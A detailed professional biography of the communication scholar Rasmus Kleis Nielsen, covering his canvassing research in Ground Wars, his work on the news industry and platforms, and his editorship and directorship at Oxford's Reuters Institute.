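# Rasmus Kleis Nielsen: a professional biography

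## Education and early posts, to 2014

Rasmus Kleis Nielsen is a Danish scholar of political communication and news. He is a professor in the Department of Communication at the University of Copenhagen and, according to his own biography, directed the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford from 2018 to 2024. His career matters to people who study news because he has spent much of it testing popular claims about the media, such as the claim that the internet killed the newspaper, against evidence from ordinary newspapers and politicians, often in several countries.

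Political communication is the study of how politicians, news media and citizens exchange information and try to influence one another. It covers both party advertisements on television and volunteers' doorstep conversations with voters. The Reuters Institute, founded in 2006, is a centre where academics study journalism and working journalists from around the world hold fellowships. In 2013 Nielsen attended the 30th-anniversary weekend of the fellowship programme, which is older than the institute. The chief executive of the New York Times Company and the editors of *Le Monde* and Canada's *Globe and Mail* spoke there about the state of their businesses.

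### Copenhagen, Essex and Columbia

The University of Oxford's staff page, *Rasmus Nielsen*, has the fullest list of his degrees: a BA and an MSc in political science from Copenhagen, an MA with distinction in political theory from Essex, and a PhD with distinction in communications from Columbia University in New York. The page gives no years, but he finished the doctorate between April 2009 and June 2010. *Personalized Political Communication* (Nielsen, 2009), a paper for a Chicago conference that April, lists him as a "PhD Student", and on 8 June 2010 he spoke in London as a postdoctoral fellow. The earlier degrees are harder to date, though he was already reviewing books for Danish political science journals in 2003.

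The earliest entries in *Articles+more*, the publication list on Nielsen's website, are mostly political theory. He reviewed Roland Barthes and Peter Sloterdijk, and published a Danish article in 2006 whose title translates roughly as "The epistemological Fall" and another in 2007 called "Hegemony, radical democracy, populism". The terms in the 2007 title are those of Ernesto Laclau, an Argentine theorist who taught for many years at Essex. Nielsen's later interests first appear in a couple of reviews of books on the internet and democracy, including one in 2008 of Philip Howard's *New Media Campaigns and the Managed Citizen*. Three years later, he disputed the idea of the "managed citizen" in print, using his own fieldwork in American campaigns. He and Howard later wrote six papers and reports together.

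At Columbia he joined an interdisciplinary doctoral programme. Columbia Journalism School's *Ph.D. in Communications* now describes a programme in which students put together their own course of study from the humanities, the social sciences and the professional schools, guided by an interdisciplinary faculty committee. He also taught at the university's School of International and Public Affairs, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Rasmus Kleis Nielsen*. His courses at Columbia covered European politics and international relations, subjects fairly distant from his research.

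In the acknowledgments of *Ground Wars* (2012), the book on door-to-door campaigning that grew out of his doctoral work, Nielsen names four scholars he learned from, including Michael Schudson, Todd Gitlin and Herbert Gans. Schudson is a sociologist and historian of American news. Gitlin had written about how the press and television covered the student movement of the 1960s, in which he had been a leader. Gans spent long stretches in the newsrooms of two television networks and two news magazines to write *Deciding What's News* (1979). He is probably the nearest model for Nielsen's early method, ethnography, in which a researcher spends months among people at work and records what they do as well as what they say about it. Gans later called *Ground Wars* "a sterling example of political ethnography" in a blurb that the digital library service Hoopla reprints, though his praise carries slightly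 less weight because Nielsen had thanked him in the book.

The fourth was David Stark, a sociologist of organisations. The Center on Organizational Innovation's *David Stark* describes his fieldwork in Hungarian factories before and after 1989, in Manhattan new media start-ups before and after the dot-com crash, and in a trading room before and after the September 11th attacks. Stark repeatedly studied how organisations cope once the conditions they grew up in have gone, and Nielsen would soon ask much the same question about newspapers.

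In 2009 Nielsen spent six weeks at Harvard's Berkman Center, which studies the internet and society. Several of the readers he thanks in the book later became his co-authors. Daniel Kreiss and David Karpf, who were both studying how the internet was changing American campaigns and advocacy groups, later joined him in arguing for a different way of doing political communication research. He later wrote *Avoiding the News* with Ruth Palmer and Benjamin Toff.

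### From campaigns to newspapers

By the summer of 2010 Nielsen was at the Reuters Institute, and his main subject had become the news industry. This focus was new for him, but the shift was gradual. He published an article on letters to the editor that same year and, in 2012, another on how newspapers began to blog. Newspapers in the United States were losing money and staff, and many people assumed that the internet was to blame and that the same would happen in the rest of the world.

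In a talk in London that June, Nielsen challenged both assumptions, drawing on research with David Levy, then the institute's director. The two had compared the newspaper industries of the United States, France and Finland from 1998 to 2007. They found that decline had often begun well before the internet arrived and that it differed greatly between countries. Leaving aside losses caused directly by the recession, they also judged the decline slow enough to give most established publishers time for what they called "a managed transition" to a smaller but still central role.

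He made the same kind of comparison on his blog that August, when the Washington Post Company sold *Newsweek* and American commentators were announcing the end of the stand-alone news magazine. Nielsen argued that the internet alone could not explain the decline, because *Der Spiegel* had fared better in Germany, where internet use was comparable. *Newsweek*'s revenue had fallen 38 per cent in two years, to $165 million. *Der Spiegel*'s had fallen about 15 per cent over the same period, to an estimated €300 million, in a country with little more than a quarter of the American population.

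*The Changing Business of Journalism and its Implications for Democracy*, which Levy and Nielsen edited, came out at the end of 2010 and widened the comparison. Nielsen (2011) described its contents in *Good reads*, a series of posts on his website. It had chapters on the press in Germany, Finland, France, the United States, Brazil and India, with Schudson writing the American one, and two more on the economics of the business and on online news. The book was about the commercial companies that had supplied most of the news in much of the world for most of the twentieth century, and what their troubles meant for democracy. The comparison was evidence against a single worldwide crisis, since new technology and a weak economy had together put the press in deep trouble in some countries, while in others it was growing fast.

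The growth in India and Brazil is weaker evidence than it may seem, because far smaller shares of their populations than of the American one were online in 2010. A reader could object that the internet had not yet spread widely enough there to have an effect. France and Finland make the better test. The dates are a bigger problem, because the figures in the June talk stop at 2007, and in 2013 Nielsen wrote of "the dramatic declines of 2007-2012" at the leading papers whose heads he had just heard speak. The finding that decline was slow and manageable therefore rests on the years before the worst of it. The finding that decline began before the internet, and differed by country, holds up better because it does not depend on what happened afterwards.

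He held colleagues to the same standard. In July 2010 the institute launched a report on the British general election by Nic Newman, a digital media specialist. Newman had written that online news sites were the most important source of election news for people aged 18 to 24. At the launch the media scholar Steven Barnett objected that the survey could not show this, and Newman agreed. Nielsen then explained on his blog that Newman had recruited his respondents by email and through Facebook, so they were people already online who had chosen to take part. A journalists' federation had repeated the claim as fact, and Nielsen wrote, "Maybe, but we don't know." Newman went on to lead the Digital News Report, the institute's annual international survey of how people use news and what they think of it, and Nielsen has co-authored it since 2015.

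### Two jobs

On 1 January 2011 Nielsen became assistant professor of communications at Roskilde University, west of Copenhagen, and kept his Oxford fellowship. He said at the time that he would continue living in England, travel to Denmark to teach, and take up the Roskilde post full time on 1 September 2012. By early 2014 he was an associate professor at Roskilde and still a research fellow at Oxford's Reuters Institute.

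Nielsen also wrote about the news industry for the institute. He and Geert Linnebank published a report on public support for the media in 2011. *Survival Is Success*, written with Nicola Bruno in 2012, examined journalistic start-ups in Western Europe. He also produced reports on Danish news habits in 2013 and 2014 with Kim Schrøder, a colleague at Roskilde.

Nielsen also continued to study politicians. With Cristian Vaccari, he collected data on candidates in competitive districts in the 2010 US House elections. Of the 112 candidates from each party, 110 Republicans and 92 Democrats were on Twitter. The median Republican had 494 followers and the median Democrat 255, at a time when Barack Obama had almost six million. Earl Pomeroy, a long-serving Democrat from North Dakota, had six on the night he lost his seat. Nielsen concluded that understanding Twitter's role in politics requires looking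 at the median candidate and those with almost no followers, as well as the successes. Follower counts leave out voters reached indirectly, for instance through reporters who read Twitter, but they are enough to rule out direct contact with large numbers of voters for most candidates.

In 2013 Nielsen applied the same argument to newspapers, drawing the parallel with the Obama campaign himself. After a conference on journalism research in Cardiff, he complained that everyone discussing digital strategy used the same few examples, chiefly the *New York Times*, the financial dailies and the *Guardian*. He wrote that these companies were highly unusual, and that a regional paper in Wales or a leading title in a small country could learn relatively little from them. In February 2014 he and Robert Picard, the institute's director of research, held a conference in Oxford on local journalism, with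 32 papers on 16 countries. They argued that it was needed because most journalists work at the local level, while most research on journalism is about other kinds of journalism.

Nielsen and the political scientist Raymond Kuhn edited *Political Journalism in Transition* (2014), a book on political reporting in Western Europe. Their introduction described a mixture of change and continuity. Nielsen's own chapter, "Americanization revisited", compared Western European political reporting with its American counterpart. Americanisation is the idea that commercial pressure makes other countries' media increasingly similar to those of the United States. He had already tested the structural side of this idea in a 2013 article on six affluent democracies between 2000 and 2009, and reported no such convergence. The article appeared in the *International Journal of Press/Politics*, which he would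 soon edit.

Another 2013 article, on media subsidies in six Western democracies, may help explain why old differences last. Nielsen called the subsidies "frozen" and described a case of policy drift, in which governments leave a rule alone while the world around it changes, so its effects change too. Each country entered the digital period with its own inherited arrangements and largely kept them.

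By the winter of 2013–14, Nielsen was also studying platforms such as Google and Facebook, through which much of the public finds news made by others. For a workshop in Groningen, he started from gatekeeping, an old term in journalism research for deciding which information reaches the public. He distinguished three kinds online. Editors choose what appears on a news site, search engines rank pages largely by the links between them, and social networks select according to a user's connections and tastes. Survey data from seven countries again showed national differences. News sites were the most common route to online news in Denmark and Britain, search engines in France and Italy, and social networks in Spain. He linked these differences to the strength of newspapers and public broadcasters in each country, and in Spain to a wider loss of faith in institutions. With only seven countries,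 this explanation is plausible but largely untested. In all seven, search and social media had come to rival news sites within a decade.

In the same period, Nielsen began to criticise his own discipline. In an article based on a 2012 lecture to Danish media researchers, he argued that political communication research had narrowed since the 1960s, according to the abstract he posted in *Goodbye to 2014, good-day to 2015* (Nielsen, 2014). He said the field had once mixed disciplines and methods but now relied on social psychology, parts of political science and the study of media effects. He thought this left it poorly equipped to explain how people experience politics or how new technology affects institutions, though he granted that the dominant approach had taught the field a great deal. With Karpf and Kreiss, he called for a return to field research. In May 2014, they and Matthew Powers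 organised a meeting in Seattle for scholars who use interviews and observation, with 32 papers on the programme.

That month, the American Political Science Association also gave *Ground Wars* its Doris Graber Award, and on 27 May Nielsen received the Tietgen Award, a Danish prize for young researchers in business-oriented social science and humanities. The Reuters Institute's *Rasmus Kleis Nielsen wins Tietgen Award* (2014) mentions a stipend for international work. Nielsen said he won the Danish prize for his research on changes in the news media, a subject he had taken up in earnest only about four years earlier.

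In October he announced that he would return to Oxford in January to run the institute's research. In *Starting new job as Director of Research and Development in Oxford*, Nielsen (2014) said the job was to expand its international research and build closer ties with journalists and media managers. He took a leave of absence from Roskilde.

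## Ground Wars and the study of door-to-door campaigning

Princeton University Press published *Ground Wars: Personalized Communication in Political Campaigns* in early 2012. The book is about how American campaigns talk to voters one at a time, at the door and over the phone. Campaigners call this work the ground war, as opposed to the "air war" of advertising and press relations. Nielsen's academic term for it is personalized political communication, an idea he had set out in his 2009 Chicago conference paper.

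### People as media

In that paper Nielsen defined the term as communication pursued systematically, with political intent, through "people working as media". Advertisements reach voters through screens, press work through news outlets, and canvasses through people. Neighbours arguing about an election fall outside the definition because nobody sent them, whereas a canvasser arrives with an organisation's list of addresses and its script. The organisation is using the canvasser as an intermediary, much as it uses a broadcaster when it buys airtime, even though the conversation on the doorstep may be face to face.

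Nielsen thought researchers had missed this because they divided communication into mass media and informal conversation. He traced the habit to Paul Lazarsfeld, the sociologist whose election studies of the 1940s and 1950s founded much of the field. After studying the 1940 election in an Ohio county, Lazarsfeld admitted that face-to-face contact had done most to change opinions, and that he had learned too late how much the local Republican machine mattered. In his next election study, in Elmira, New York, in 1948, two research assistants wrote the chapter on the parties and judged the parties' efforts ineffective. Yet among people who had not intended to vote, 33 per cent of those contacted by a party voted, compared with 25 per cent of the rest. Nielsen noticed that this eight-point gap was close to the effect that the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green later found in experiments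 with paid canvassers. The match may be partly coincidence, since the parties in Elmira chose whom to visit and could have picked people who were more likely to vote.

Among contemporary works, Nielsen argued mainly against Pippa Norris's *A Virtuous Circle* (2000), which treated canvassing as a leftover from an earlier age of campaigning and expected face-to-face contact to decline further. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, the share of respondents who said a party had contacted them instead rose from 17.3 per cent in 1956 to 19.2 per cent in 1990 and 43.9 per cent in 2004. A consultant to George W. Bush also said that the Republicans had increased the ground war's share of their spending from 30 per cent in 2000 to 50 per cent in 2004. Nielsen acknowledged in a note that the survey figures include phone calls and that he could not separate personal calls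 from recorded ones, so recorded calls may account for some of the increase.

### Ten months in two campaigns

Surveys could count campaigns' contacts with voters, and experiments could measure their effect on turnout, but neither could show how campaigns organised the work. From February to November 2008 Nielsen volunteered for two Democrats in competitive races for the US House of Representatives, Jim Himes in Connecticut, who won, and Linda Stender in New Jersey, who lost. He worked as an ethnographer, keeping a research diary and spending hundreds of hours in campaign offices, on the phone and on doorsteps. Nielsen writes in *Ground Wars*, in a line quoted in Mark Pack's review, that when colleagues asked what he had found out, he replied with "unobjectionable generalities and incomprehensible academic jargon".

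Nielsen attributed the revival of canvassing to coinciding changes in the media and in politics. Audiences had scattered across many channels and faced far more competing messages, so advertising and press coverage had become less effective. Partisan polarization left fewer people open to persuasion, while low turnout left many sympathisers who might not vote. In that position, a campaign can often gain more by getting its sympathisers to vote than by trying to convert opponents. Canvassers with a good list can visit those sympathisers individually, whereas television cannot single them out.

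In *Ground Wars Electoral field campaigning*, Joel Dignam describes how campaigns made such lists. Specialists began with official records of who was registered and how often they had voted, then added commercial consumer data and the answers from tens of thousands of earlier contacts. Each voter had a permanent number, so the record stayed with them when they moved. With this data, a campaign could predict with 80 per cent accuracy whether somebody was undecided or was a supporter who voted irregularly. Staff targeted undecided voters until the final days, then switched to irregular supporters. They did not spend time on other voters, because contact would not change those voters' behaviour.

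Terry McAuliffe, then chair of the Democratic National Committee, promised that a database called Demzilla would produce names and phone numbers for any city block within six seconds. Nielsen commented, "Shame it didn't work." The party later adopted the Voter Activation Network, a commercial database, and he thought there was a good case that such dull tools mattered more in 2008 than Facebook or YouTube.

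The figures in Dignam's review imply that each extra vote costs roughly $47 in canvassers' wages. Researchers estimated that fourteen contacts at the door bring out one extra voter. A canvasser makes about three contacts an hour, so fourteen take about 4.7 hours, paid at $10 an hour.

The real cost of a vote is higher than $47, because that figure leaves out unanswered doors, the staff who recruit and supervise canvassers, the office and the database. It also assumes that the extra voter backs the right candidate. In *The Effects of Large-Scale Campaigns on Voter Turnout*, Ryan Enos and Anthony Fowler cite a pool of more than 200 turnout experiments in which canvassing raised turnout by an average of 1.0 percentage point among everyone canvassers tried to reach. That is one extra vote per hundred attempts, or about $300 a vote at Green and Gerber's estimate of $3 an attempt. Unanswered doors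 explain part of the gap between $47 and $300, and the larger pool, which includes unpublished experiments, probably explains some of the rest.

No House candidate has enough staff to contact voters on this scale. Candidates rely on what Nielsen called a campaign assemblage, a temporary alliance of staff, allied groups, volunteers and paid part-timers. An earlier generation relied on a party and its loyal supporters. Staff work in a hierarchy that dissolves after election day, but allied groups return at every election with longer-term aims, so staff have to negotiate with them. Allied groups can also have far more money than the candidate. According to figures Nielsen collected, the Democrat Tom Barrett spent $2.9 million in Wisconsin's 2012 recall election, while outside groups supporting him, many of them unions, spent $15.5 million.

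Staff and volunteers clashed because staff had targets for the number of calls and door knocks, while volunteers wanted to be part of something. Many volunteers doubted that the calls worked, disliked the scripts and resented staff who never spoke to voters themselves. In one episode that Dignam quotes, somebody on a campaign scoffs, "Policy work? Geez, that's like five minutes every week." The campaign needed phone calls. Canvassers felt the pressure for numbers too, and might be wondering how to end a conversation as soon as it had begun.

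Pack recounts that conversations rarely followed the scripts, even when canvassers started with the official wording, which they did not always do. Canvassers received little training, and some complained that fast-food companies had prepared them better. Nielsen concluded that American campaigns are less tightly controlled than their professional image implies. He also concluded that canvassing is not a purer, more grassroots form of politics, since staff use databases to decide which doors volunteers knock on. The canvassers' departures from the script are slightly at odds with his 2009 paper, which compared a phone volunteer reading prepared lines to a television advertisement.

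### Does targeting widen or narrow the electorate?

Campaigns that use a database to decide whom to visit are also deciding whom to ignore. Marshall Ganz, a veteran organiser who had worked on Robert Kennedy's 1968 primary campaign in California, had warned since the early 1990s that precise targeting would narrow the electorate, as campaigns spoke to ever fewer people. Peter Wielhouwer argued in the early 2000s that better data would widen the electorate, because campaigns would also find people worth contacting whom they had previously missed.

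Nielsen answered that targeting can do either, depending on how close the race is. Campaigns used to choose whom to contact by neighbourhood and demographic group, so they would miss an irregular Democratic voter on a Republican street. With a database, they can find that voter, and in a close race they have good reason to visit. If the stakes are high enough, they will also register new voters, as Bush's campaigns did among conservative Christians and Barack Obama's did among African Americans, Latinos and students. In a safe district, a campaign can use the same database to contact only the committed supporters who turn out every time. Since most American districts are safe, Ganz's fear would come true in more places than Wielhouwer's hope.

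Soon after the 2012 presidential election, Nielsen wrote that the preliminary figures showed "exactly" this pattern. He relied on *Turnout Steady in Swing States and Down in Others* (2012), in which the forecaster Nate Silver found turnout steady or rising in the swing states and down by about nine per cent elsewhere. Silver also wrote that several million votes probably remained uncounted in California alone. Later figures gave Nielsen's argument weaker support. USA Today (2012) reported that turnout had fallen by 1.9 percentage points in battleground states and 4.1 points in the others, so it held up better where the campaigns competed, as Nielsen expected, but still fell across the battleground states as a whole. Hurricane Sandy, which struck New York and New Jersey just over a week before election day, probably accounts for some of the difference, because turnout fell by 8.5 points in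 New York and nearly five in New Jersey, neither of them a battleground.

Turnout might have fallen further without the canvassers. Enos and Fowler tested this by comparing people who lived in the same television market but on different sides of a state line. Viewers around Denver, for example, saw the same advertisements whether they lived in Colorado, a battleground state, or in Wyoming, which neither party contested. Using records on virtually every eligible voter in the country, they estimated that the 2012 ground campaign raised turnout by about seven percentage points in the most heavily targeted states and brought out 2.6 million people who would not otherwise have voted. The method assumes that living in a battleground state does not itself make people more likely to vote. They checked this with surveys from before the general election campaign and found similar interest in politics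 and intentions to vote on both sides of the state line.

This is much better evidence than the raw turnout figures that campaigns widen the electorate in close races. It also supports a concern Nielsen had raised in a talk that February. According to Royal Holloway's *Rasmus Kleis Nielsen Speaking on his Major New Book, "Ground Wars"* (2012), he argued that canvassing gets more people involved in politics but encourages campaigns to cater to the most polarized or most apathetic voters. Enos and Fowler found the largest effects among likely partisans and thought campaigns might be producing a more partisan set of voters.

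Enos and Fowler also found nearly identical effects on turnout among Democrats and Republicans, which counts against an argument Nielsen made in September 2012. The political scientist Larry Bartels held that rival campaigns usually have similar resources and cancel each other out. Nielsen disputed this by contrasting Obama's centralised organisation with the looser collection of groups behind Mitt Romney, which the law barred from coordinating with one another. Bartels seems to have been closer to the truth about the balance between the parties in getting out the vote in 2012, even though their combined efforts changed who voted.

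The claim that targeting narrows the electorate in safe places is harder to check. Enos and Fowler's comparison cannot show whether databases made campaigns neglect Wyoming more than they otherwise would have. Nielsen predicted that most Americans, living in uncompetitive places, would hear "less and less" from campaigns. If that had depressed turnout there, the turnout gap between battleground states and the rest should have kept growing. National Popular Vote's *Voter turnout is higher in "battleground" states* (2026) puts battleground turnout above the rest by 9 per cent in 2008, 16 per cent in 2012, and 11 per cent in 2016, 2020 and 2024. The group campaigns against the winner-take-all system that creates battlegrounds, and the list of battleground states changes, but its figures show no steady widening. In *Micro-targeting, the quantified persuasion* (2017), Daniel Kreiss, who had written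 a book on how Democrats developed their campaign technology, called the evidence of widespread harm from such targeting generally thin and suggested that the anxiety over it is really about democracy itself.

### Readers and open questions

The Doris Graber Award committee unanimously chose *Ground Wars* as the best book on political communication of the previous ten years. Norris's *A Virtuous Circle*, which Nielsen had criticised in Chicago, had won the award in 2006. In the *International Journal of Press/Politics*, Dennis W. Johnson called *Ground Wars* "a groundbreaking study" (quoted in Nielsen, 2014, *Nice new review of "Ground Wars"*). Johnson expected it to prove as valuable as Green and Gerber's *Get Out the Vote*, the standard work on the turnout experiments.

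Campaigners were divided about how much they had learned. Pack, a British Liberal Democrat, was amused at how much "heavy weather" political scientists make of things that people with direct experience have known for years. He still found the chapters on databases among the best short histories of the subject, and liked the book's comparison of canvassers to coffee-chain staff, whose head offices also struggle to control what they say. Benjamin Kallos, a New York political consultant and council candidate, called the book "an essential new bible". Pack's complaint is partly fair, but, as Nielsen argued, little of what campaigners knew had reached the academic literature. Betsy Super (2013) made a more damaging criticism from the academic side in *Political Studies Review*, that the book brings in ideas such as institutional racism and political participation without connecting them to the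 large bodies of research on each.

In September 2012 *Mobilizing Ideas*, a blog run by a centre at the University of Notre Dame, devoted a month of essays to *Ground Wars*. In *Organizing as a Campaign Strategy*, Ganz welcomed the book but wanted to distinguish personal contact used as a marketing technique from personal contact that turns people into organisers. His example was Howard Dean's 2004 primary campaign in New Hampshire, where young canvassers who were burning out learned to recruit hosts for about 1,000 house meetings, which drew some 10,000 people. Several of the organisers went on to build Obama's field operation in 2008. Nielsen published a reply to some of the essays and, in *Essay dialogue around "Ground Wars"* (2012), called the discussion "very interesting".

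If Ganz is right, some of the friction Nielsen recorded may be specific to one way of running a campaign. Volunteers who resent being handed a script might behave differently if they were trained and given responsibility for a neighbourhood. Nielsen's study of two House races could not settle this, and money may limit how many campaigns try this approach. Hahrie Han and Elizabeth McKenna (2014), in *Engaging Voters Can Kickstart Community Activism*, complained that campaign leaders still gave their field programmes too few resources, which often made the programmes less effective.

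Nielsen's evidence has other gaps. He studied two Democratic campaigns in a year when Obama was drawing unusual numbers of volunteers to the party. Both races were competitive, so he could observe campaigns trying to enlarge the electorate but could not observe the opposite in a safe district. In *Ground Wars, one year on*, Nielsen (2013) listed what he thought others should study next: how Republicans and Democrats differ, how candidates work with outside groups since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision freed those groups to spend more, whether heavily promoted campaign technologies do what their makers promise, and how ground wars develop in countries with higher turnout and less polarization.

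The last of these tests his explanation for the revival of canvassing. In Australia, where voting is compulsory, campaigns have little need to get supporters to the polls. Dignam, who worked on a Senate campaign there, describes longer, unscripted conversations meant to persuade, which is roughly what Nielsen's argument would predict. France fits the argument less well. French turnout is much higher than American, yet before the first round of the 2012 presidential election François Hollande's Socialists canvassed on an American scale, with 80,000 volunteers and 3.8 million doors opened. But they concentrated on areas with high abstention or strong Socialist support, so they were also trying to mobilise their own side. A party figure said that turnout had risen by between 3 and 5 per cent wherever they canvassed, but did not compare these places with similar ones they had not canvassed.

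## Editor, research director and director at Oxford, 2015–2024

On 1 January 2015 Nielsen became director of research at the Reuters Institute and succeeded Silvio Waisbord as editor of the *International Journal of Press/Politics*, an academic journal founded in 1996 for international research on news media and politics. The Reuters Institute's *RISJ announcement* (2015) reports that the journal ranked 11th of 74 communication journals and 17th of 156 political science journals, based on citations.

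### The journal and the case for fieldwork

In *Inaugural Int' Journal of Press/Politics Editorial*, Nielsen explained how he would decide which papers to send to reviewers, using the three parts of the journal's title as tests. To count as international, a paper had to matter beyond the country it studied, "whether that country is the United States or Uzbekistan". Researchers who studied a single country could meet this test by specifying the conditions under which their results would hold elsewhere, or by offering a theory or method and explaining how others could apply it.

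He defined the other two tests, press and politics, broadly. The press meant news media of every kind, including soft news and punditry, on any platform. Politics included interest groups, social movements and policymaking between elections, as well as campaigns. The ideal article covered all three. Papers that covered fewer than two, or that mattered only to specialists in one subfield, could expect "a (polite) desk reject".

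These tests concern a paper's subject and audience, so a paper could pass whether it was based on a survey experiment or a year in a newsroom. But the rule against papers for specialists came from Nielsen's 2014 complaint that his discipline had become too narrow. He suggested that it learn from two neighbouring fields, audience research and journalism studies, which both use a wider range of methods.

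In June 2015 he, Daniel Kreiss, David Karpf and Matthew Powers published a set of articles meant to show what those methods could do. According to the Reuters Institute's *International Journal of Communication Special Section* (2015), the contributors used field research, interviews and focus groups to study subjects such as government public relations and fact-checking sites. Such methods are most useful when a subject is changing quickly and researchers do not yet know what to count. *Ground Wars* had shown this strength as well as the main drawback, which is that months of fieldwork may cover only a couple of cases.

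Nielsen also started an annual conference for the journal. It was first held in Oxford in September 2015, and the best papers went on to peer review. The programme for the fourth, in October 2018, lists 28 papers, including comparisons of seven and 17 countries, a study of election rallies in sub-Saharan Africa and another of journalists covering the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. He was attracting international work by then, but it is hard to tell from the titles whether the mix of methods had changed.

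Nielsen edited the journal from 2015 to 2018, although his own website gives 2015 to 2017. In *Fourth annual International Journal of Press/Politics conference, program*, Nielsen (2018) wrote that he would step down at the end of December 2018. Cristian Vaccari, his co-author on the study of candidates' Twitter followings, succeeded him. Vaccari had joined the journal as book review editor in 2015, and an editorial by him appeared in the first issue of 2019. A later OxTEC profile, *Rasmus Kleis Nielsen*, describes Nielsen as both editor of the journal and director of the institute, but he held both posts only from October to December 2018.

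### Advising governments

The Danish Society for Business Education had given Nielsen the Tietgen Award for work of practical use to the news industry, and his Oxford job required similar work. In September 2017 the university made him its first Professor of Political Communication. This was a title rather than a new post, so he continued to direct the institute's research. The Reuters Institute (2017) reported that David Levy, then its director, credited him with building "an exceptional research team".

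At the end of 2014, Nielsen predicted for Harvard's Nieman Lab that the power of Google and Facebook would become a political issue, and that countries would respond differently. By January 2018 governments wanted advice on the companies he studied, and that month the European Commission appointed him to its High Level Expert Group on Fake News and Online Disinformation. Its 39 members included journalists, fact-checkers, academics and representatives of Google, Facebook and Twitter. They reported on 12 March, two months after the Commission announced the group.

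The expert group advised the Commission to stop using the phrase "fake news", because powerful people had adopted it to dismiss coverage they disliked. The group preferred "disinformation", meaning false or misleading information designed to cause public harm or make a profit. *EU Expert Group on Fake News Releases Final Report*, by the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2018), lists the group's other proposals, which were more openness about online news, better media literacy, tools for users and journalists, support for a diverse press, and continued research. Platforms would follow a voluntary code of practice from January 2019, with a review that March, before the European elections. The group warned that regulating disinformation could be "a blunt and risky instrument", which Douek thought Germany and Britain might take as a rebuke.

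Nielsen and three other members defended the result in the Reuters Institute's *Six Key Points from the EU High Level Group’s New Report*. They called it a compromise and argued that governments should limit themselves to funding research and carefully evaluated education until somebody had adequately measured the scale and effects of disinformation. Nielsen had been similarly cautious about the election survey in 2010, but here waiting for evidence gave the platforms a good deal of influence over when it would arrive. They held much of the missing evidence, and their promise to share data, as Douek noted, lacked specifics.

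He was much less patient about support for journalism. In November 2020 he became chair of a 17-member working group on how to fund it, set up by the Forum on Information and Democracy, which was founded by 11 civil society organisations. Sameer Padania and a team of rapporteurs wrote the group's report, *A New Deal for Journalism*, published in June 2021. They proposed that countries put up to 0.1 per cent of GDP a year into journalism. They also recommended vouchers or tax relief that would let citizens choose which media to support, full transparency about who owns the media, and international taxes on digital platforms (Forum on Information and Democracy, 2021).

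Nielsen did not mention the 0.1 per cent in his foreword. Nielsen (2021), in *Less talk, more action?*, instead set out four policies that he said had already proved workable:

- tax exemptions and direct subsidies for private media, as in Denmark
- well-funded public service media with protection from political pressure, as in Britain
- easier rules and better incentives for non-profit news
- a share of foreign aid for independent media abroad

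He wanted governments to stop tying support to print and broadcasting, a problem he had described in his 2013 article on "frozen" subsidies. He warned that without safeguards for free expression, the same policies could help a state capture its press. His examples are good evidence that democracies can adopt such policies and keep them. He did not estimate how much journalism they pay for that would not otherwise exist, which a finance ministry would probably want to know.

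### Running the institute

Nielsen succeeded Levy as director on 1 October 2018. In the Reuters Institute's announcement, he said he wanted the institute to empower "a new generation of leaders in news" and help them reinvent their profession and the organisations behind it, which meant training many more people.

The institute's figures suggest that it grew while Nielsen was director. Annual participation in its programmes for journalists rose from 20 to more than 200, and in its leadership programmes from 32 to more than 200. Annual income rose from about £3 million to about £4.5 million. The Reuters Institute chose these figures to celebrate his tenure in its 2024 farewell announcement.

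The growth had begun under Levy. Staff and funding more than tripled during his ten years as director, growing roughly 12 per cent a year, compared with about 7 per cent under Nielsen, though Levy started from a smaller base. British consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2018 and 2024, so income under Nielsen grew by closer to a fifth in real terms.

Nearly all of the tenfold rise in journalists came from the Oxford Climate Journalism Network, launched in 2022, which takes about 200 journalists a year through a six-month course. The Reuters Institute's *Annual Report 2023/2024* lists 19 journalist fellows, about as many as when Nielsen took over. More than 700 people applied for the network's 200 places in 2024. Participants say they finish the course more confident about covering climate change, but a comparison of their reporting before and after would be stronger evidence. The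 leadership programmes had 292 participants from 57 countries that year.

Nielsen stepped down at the end of September 2024. Mitali Mukherjee, an Indian business journalist who had run the programmes for journalists since 2022, succeeded him as acting director and became director in 2025.

### How the Digital News Report is made

The institute's best-known publication, the Digital News Report, grew from ten countries in 2014 to 47 markets in 2024. The polling company YouGov asks about 2,000 people in each market the same core questions online. It recruits them from panels of people who have agreed to take surveys, and sets quotas so that each sample roughly matches the population by age, gender and region. Local specialists write many of the country pages.

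Asking the same questions everywhere lets researchers compare countries and follow changes over time, as Nielsen had tried to do with much more limited data in 2010. With 2,000 respondents, a figure near 50 per cent can be off by about two percentage points in either direction by chance alone.

A bigger problem is that an online survey cannot reach people who are offline. Nielsen had made this point about Nic Newman's election survey in 2010, and the report the two men now wrote together had the same limitation. Quotas keep young and heavy internet users from dominating the sample, but older people who answer online surveys may still get news quite differently from people of the same age who are offline. The survey therefore tends to overstate online news use and understate the use of print and television, and the error is likely largest in poorer countries, where more people are offline.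 People also misremember how much news they use, which a larger sample would not fix.

### Maria Ressa and the trust scores

The most serious dispute about the survey concerned a different question, how much people trust particular news brands. Respondents rate each listed brand from 0 to 10. The institute counts 6 or more as trust, 4 or less as distrust, and 5 as neither.

In the Philippines the list included Rappler, an independent news site run by Maria Ressa, who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Ressa had been convicted of "cyberlibel" and faced further charges over Rappler's work. She had also sat on the institute's advisory board, and Rappler had quoted Nielsen as "proud to welcome" her and seven other new members. Rappler's opponents used its low score in the 2022 report to call it the least trusted news organisation in the country.

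Nielsen called this "false and misleading" in a statement from the Reuters Institute, pointing out that every country page warned readers not to treat the scores as a ranking of the most trusted brands. He interpreted Rappler's score as the "cost of courage", since politicians and their supporters attack media that hold them to account, and some of the public believe the attacks.

Ressa resigned from the board that year and went public in June 2023, when the next report again included the scores. This time 47 per cent of respondents trusted Rappler and 33 per cent distrusted it. A column in *The Manila Times* (2023) noted that this was the lowest trust and the highest distrust among the 15 brands listed. Still, more respondents trusted Rappler than distrusted it, and the list was far from complete, with *The Manila Times* among the brands left out.

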